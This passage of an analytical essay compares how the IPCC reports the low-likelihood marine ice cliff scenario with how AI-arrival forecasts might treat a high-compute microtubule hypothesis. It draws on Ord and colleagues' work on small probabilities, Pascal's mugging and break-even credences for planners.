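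Morlighem and colleagues tested the idea on Thwaites with three ice-sheet models. They used a newer rule for cliff failure, based on detailed simulations of ice breaking, in which cliffs stand until they reach 135 metres. They removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for a century. The glacier's edge stayed roughly where it was, because few of the exposed cliffs were tall enough to fail and the ice behind them sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliffs. In another test, they pushed the glacier back into a deeper basin for 50 years before removing the floating ice. The edge retreated slightly and stopped. Ice would have to break off 25 times faster to start a runaway retreat.

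The newer rule doesn't always give reassuring results. ICCI's *With Taller Cliffs, Marine Ice Cliff Instability Accelerates Ice Loss from Antarctica* (2021), a climate organisation's summary of a simulation study, emphasises that cliffs above 135 metres speed up ice loss. Morlighem and colleagues accept that their rule may understate how fast cliffs fail, and that Thwaites could still retreat in a different way. But in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) also found problems with DeConto and Pollard's original rule. The retreat it produced in fast-flowing glaciers soon reversed, and it predicted a retreat that nobody observes in slow-flowing areas where cliffs already exceed 80 metres.

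### What separate reporting gained and cost

The likely range never depended on cliff collapse, so the IPCC did not have to correct it after any of these results. A mixture that included the cliff model would have needed revising in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The separate range still gave cautious planners a high figure to use.

Keeping the cliff model out of the main projection also had drawbacks for the IPCC's readers. The IPCC gave no "very likely" (90%) range for sea-level rise this century and said it couldn't robustly quantify the chance of the higher outcomes. For a planner designing a sea wall to cope with a 2-metre rise by 2150, the chance of a larger rise is below 17% under the main projection and above 83% under the cliff model. Whether she should consider the wall adequate depends on how likely she thinks the cliff model is to be right, and the IPCC gave no probability for that.

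Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, some of whom helped write the IPCC's projections, defend the decision in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023). The first three IPCC reports left rapid ice loss out of their tables as improbable. Kopp and colleagues prefer the description "ambiguity", meaning that reasonable analysts can look at the same facts and reach different distributions without agreeing on how to weight them. They accept that this makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis difficult, since it needs a single distribution. They suggest that planners start with steps they won't regret and decide in advance which observations would trigger more. They also say that officials have usually reduced the projections to a few scenarios by the time they reach building codes.

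A number reported separately can also become the headline. Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024), a university announcement of Morlighem's results, describes the cliff figure as a "prediction" that the IPCC had designated "low likelihood". The IPCC does call its storyline "low-likelihood, high-impact", but it also says in its chapter that nobody can quantify that likelihood.

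An AI forecaster who copied this approach would publish the spike-based forecast alongside the date that would follow if the brain computes in microtubules. But the dangerous error is different in the two cases. Leaving out the cliffs makes the sea-level forecast less alarming, while leaving out a high-compute hypothesis moves the AI forecast earlier. An earlier forecast suits people preparing safeguards but hurts investors who lose money if AI comes late.

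### How small can a credence be?

Some people would leave quantum computation in the brain out of a forecast because they think its probability is practically zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such confidence is hard to justify. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if her argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

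P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the estimate, a thousand times the expert's own figure. One in a thousand may be too low for the chance of a flaw, since one analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals do.

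Ord and colleagues sort flaws in arguments into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, relied on sound theory, but they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Arguments with many steps are especially prone to error. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven put the chance that it would create planet-destroying matter below 2 × 10^-9 a year, but the argument had about 30 steps. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning, which they then repaired. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk on accelerator safety in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities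 below 10^-40.

Tegmark's argument against quantum computation in microtubules contained a modelling error, because he analysed a travelling kink that Orch OR doesn't use. He calculated a coherence time eleven orders of magnitude too short for the theory, and a gap that wide could easily make a reader nearly certain he was right. Corrected calculations still give times that are far too short, so his conclusion is probably right, but it is less certain than the original gap suggests.

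Suppose a forecaster thinks the corrected argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the brain has a 2% chance of doing useful quantum computation if the argument is unsound. Her credence that the brain does so should be about 0.1%. Multiplying this by the earlier figures of 30% for no other method doing the same job with less computation, and 50% for the tasks requiring that job, gives 0.015%. These inputs are guesses, but she would need very confident ones to reach one in a billion. The formula also gives little support to credences of several percent. It mainly raises extremely small credences and barely changes one that starts at 10%.

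Several independent arguments can legitimately bring the figure down, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed old stars. Similarly, if the decoherence argument about the brain fails, AI systems that do the same tasks on ordinary chips are still evidence that the tasks don't need quantum computation.

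Critics object that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that very small probabilities can be right when people understand the mechanism completely, as in a lottery, but nobody understands neurons that well.

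### Hypotheses nobody has listed

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred because nobody knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. He couldn't have included radioactivity in a mixture of hypotheses, so he could only have reserved some probability for "none of these".

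A forecaster who holds back such a reserve must also decide which side to put it on. In the biological anchors forecast, Cotra put her 10% above all the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective points out that her forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many people now expect. That error came mainly from algorithmic progress rather than the brain, but a reserve on the high side can't cover surprises on the low side. The retrospective also criticises people who argue that nothing alarming will happen because a forecast could be wrong, since it could also be wrong in the alarming direction.

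The size of the reserve should depend on how correlated the unknowns are. The IPCC expects the ice processes it is concerned about to be strongly correlated, because they all depend on how much the planet and its poles warm. Correlation also matters for estimates of the brain's computation, which multiply the number of parts by the updates per second and the FLOP per update. Suppose each of those three factors has a 10% chance of being a hundred times too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 27% chance of at least one, but only a 0.1% chance of all three, which would make the estimate a million times too low. If one underlying mistake causes all three errors, the chance of at least one falls to 10%, but the chance of all three also becomes 10%, a hundred times higher than before.

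### Routes to a lower estimate

Forecasters who worry about microtubules often forget the hypotheses that would reduce the estimate, although Carlsmith found the considerations pointing to lower numbers stronger.

The brain may average over groups of neurons. A single neuron is noisy, so a hundred of them might effectively carry one number, which a program could store once. If every neuron in one group of a hundred connects to every neuron in another, one connection could replace 10,000 synapses. If the neurons in a group all connect to different places, averaging doesn't reduce the number of connections. In Sandberg and Bostrom's list of emulation levels, tracking the average activity of groups takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what it takes to track individual spikes.

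Brains are made of slow, unreliable cells that grow from an embryo and run on about 20 watts, and evolution could change their design only through small steps that each worked. A patch of cortex that learns to detect an edge can't copy its wiring to the next patch, whereas a program can reuse the same parameters everywhere. Some of what the brain does may therefore compensate for the limits of its materials.

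Hypotheses that lower the estimate matter more than the modest size of their shifts suggests. Suppose a forecaster's central estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s. Giving 10% to a requirement of 10^12 lowers the mean of the logarithm by 0.3 orders of magnitude, while giving 1% to the microtubule hypothesis, at 10^27, raises it by 0.12. If she includes only the microtubule hypothesis, her estimate rises, though including both would lower it by 0.18. An arithmetic mean would hide this mistake because figures below 10^15 barely affect it.

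### When a tiny credence takes over

A 1% credence in the microtubule hypothesis, which requires 10^27 FLOP/s, already dominates the arithmetic mean, and someone can always propose a larger number. A one-in-a-trillion credence in the 10^43 FLOP/s needed to track every molecule would contribute 10^31 FLOP/s, a million times as much as the microtubule hypothesis does. To keep such claims from dominating the mean, the forecaster would have to lower her credences at least as fast as the claimed numbers grow, and no evidence could guide her in doing so.

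Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth handing over your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, considers the objection that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. It answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which doesn't help a forecaster whose credence is tiny.

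Using a logarithmic scale helps, but some requirements are too large even for that. The requirement for simulating a 130,000-qubit neuron by the most general method is a number with about 39,000 digits. Giving it a credence of 0.1% would raise an estimate based on the mean logarithm by about 39 orders of magnitude.

A bounded measure prevents an unlikely hypothesis from dominating the estimate. The probability that AI arrives within ten years lies between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% can't change it by more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever number comes with it. For AI dates, the bound is more than a way to avoid an unwelcome answer, because requirements of 10^27 and 10^43 FLOP/s would both put AI beyond any horizon a planner uses, and she would act the same way in either case. The argument is weaker when the large number counts lives, because a disaster that kills a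 billion people is worse than one that kills a thousand. Ord and colleagues take small probabilities seriously for that reason.

### The break-even credence

People making a decision often don't need a precise credence in the hypothesis. They can calculate the break-even credence, at which their decision would change, and judge only whether their own credence is above or below it.

Ord and colleagues did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, a disaster that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive must have a probability below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could defend a figure that low without further argument.

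Now take a plan that pays off only if AI arrives within ten years. Let p₀ be the probability of that if the high-compute hypothesis is false and p₁ the probability if it is true. Let q be the plan's cost divided by its payoff. The plan is worth doing as long as the overall probability exceeds q, so the break-even credence is

w* = (p₀ − q) / (p₀ − p₁)

We can estimate p₀ from the rough copy of Cotra's forecast. We assume that the largest models of 2026 represent about 7 × 10^28 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2020 methods, and remove the probability below that level, as before. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach about 10^39 FLOP in ten years. The probability that this would be enough is about 73%, which gives p₀. Under the microtubule hypothesis, even the lowest anchor would be 10^40 FLOP, so p₁ is close to zero.

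| Cost as a share of the payoff | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 72% | 1.4% |

Someone whose plan costs half its payoff should go ahead unless she gives the microtubule hypothesis a probability above 32%. She doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 1% or 0.1%. That difference could matter only if her plan cost about 72% or 73% of its payoff, and then she would lose little by choosing wrongly. If a hypothesis would only delay AI, leaving a 20% chance that it arrives within ten years, the threshold for the plan that costs half its payoff rises to 43%.

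The growth rate of effective compute matters far more than the microtubule hypothesis. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, the probability of AI within ten years would fall to about 40%, and the same plan wouldn't be worth doing even if the microtubule hypothesis were certainly false.

A forecaster can't do this calculation for every reader, because their costs and payoffs differ, but she can publish p₀ and p₁ so that each reader can work out their own break-even credence. A hypothesis can safely stay out of the main estimate when those break-even credences are well above any credence that informed people hold. When they fall within the range of credences that experts hold, readers need to see the hypothesis next to the main estimate.
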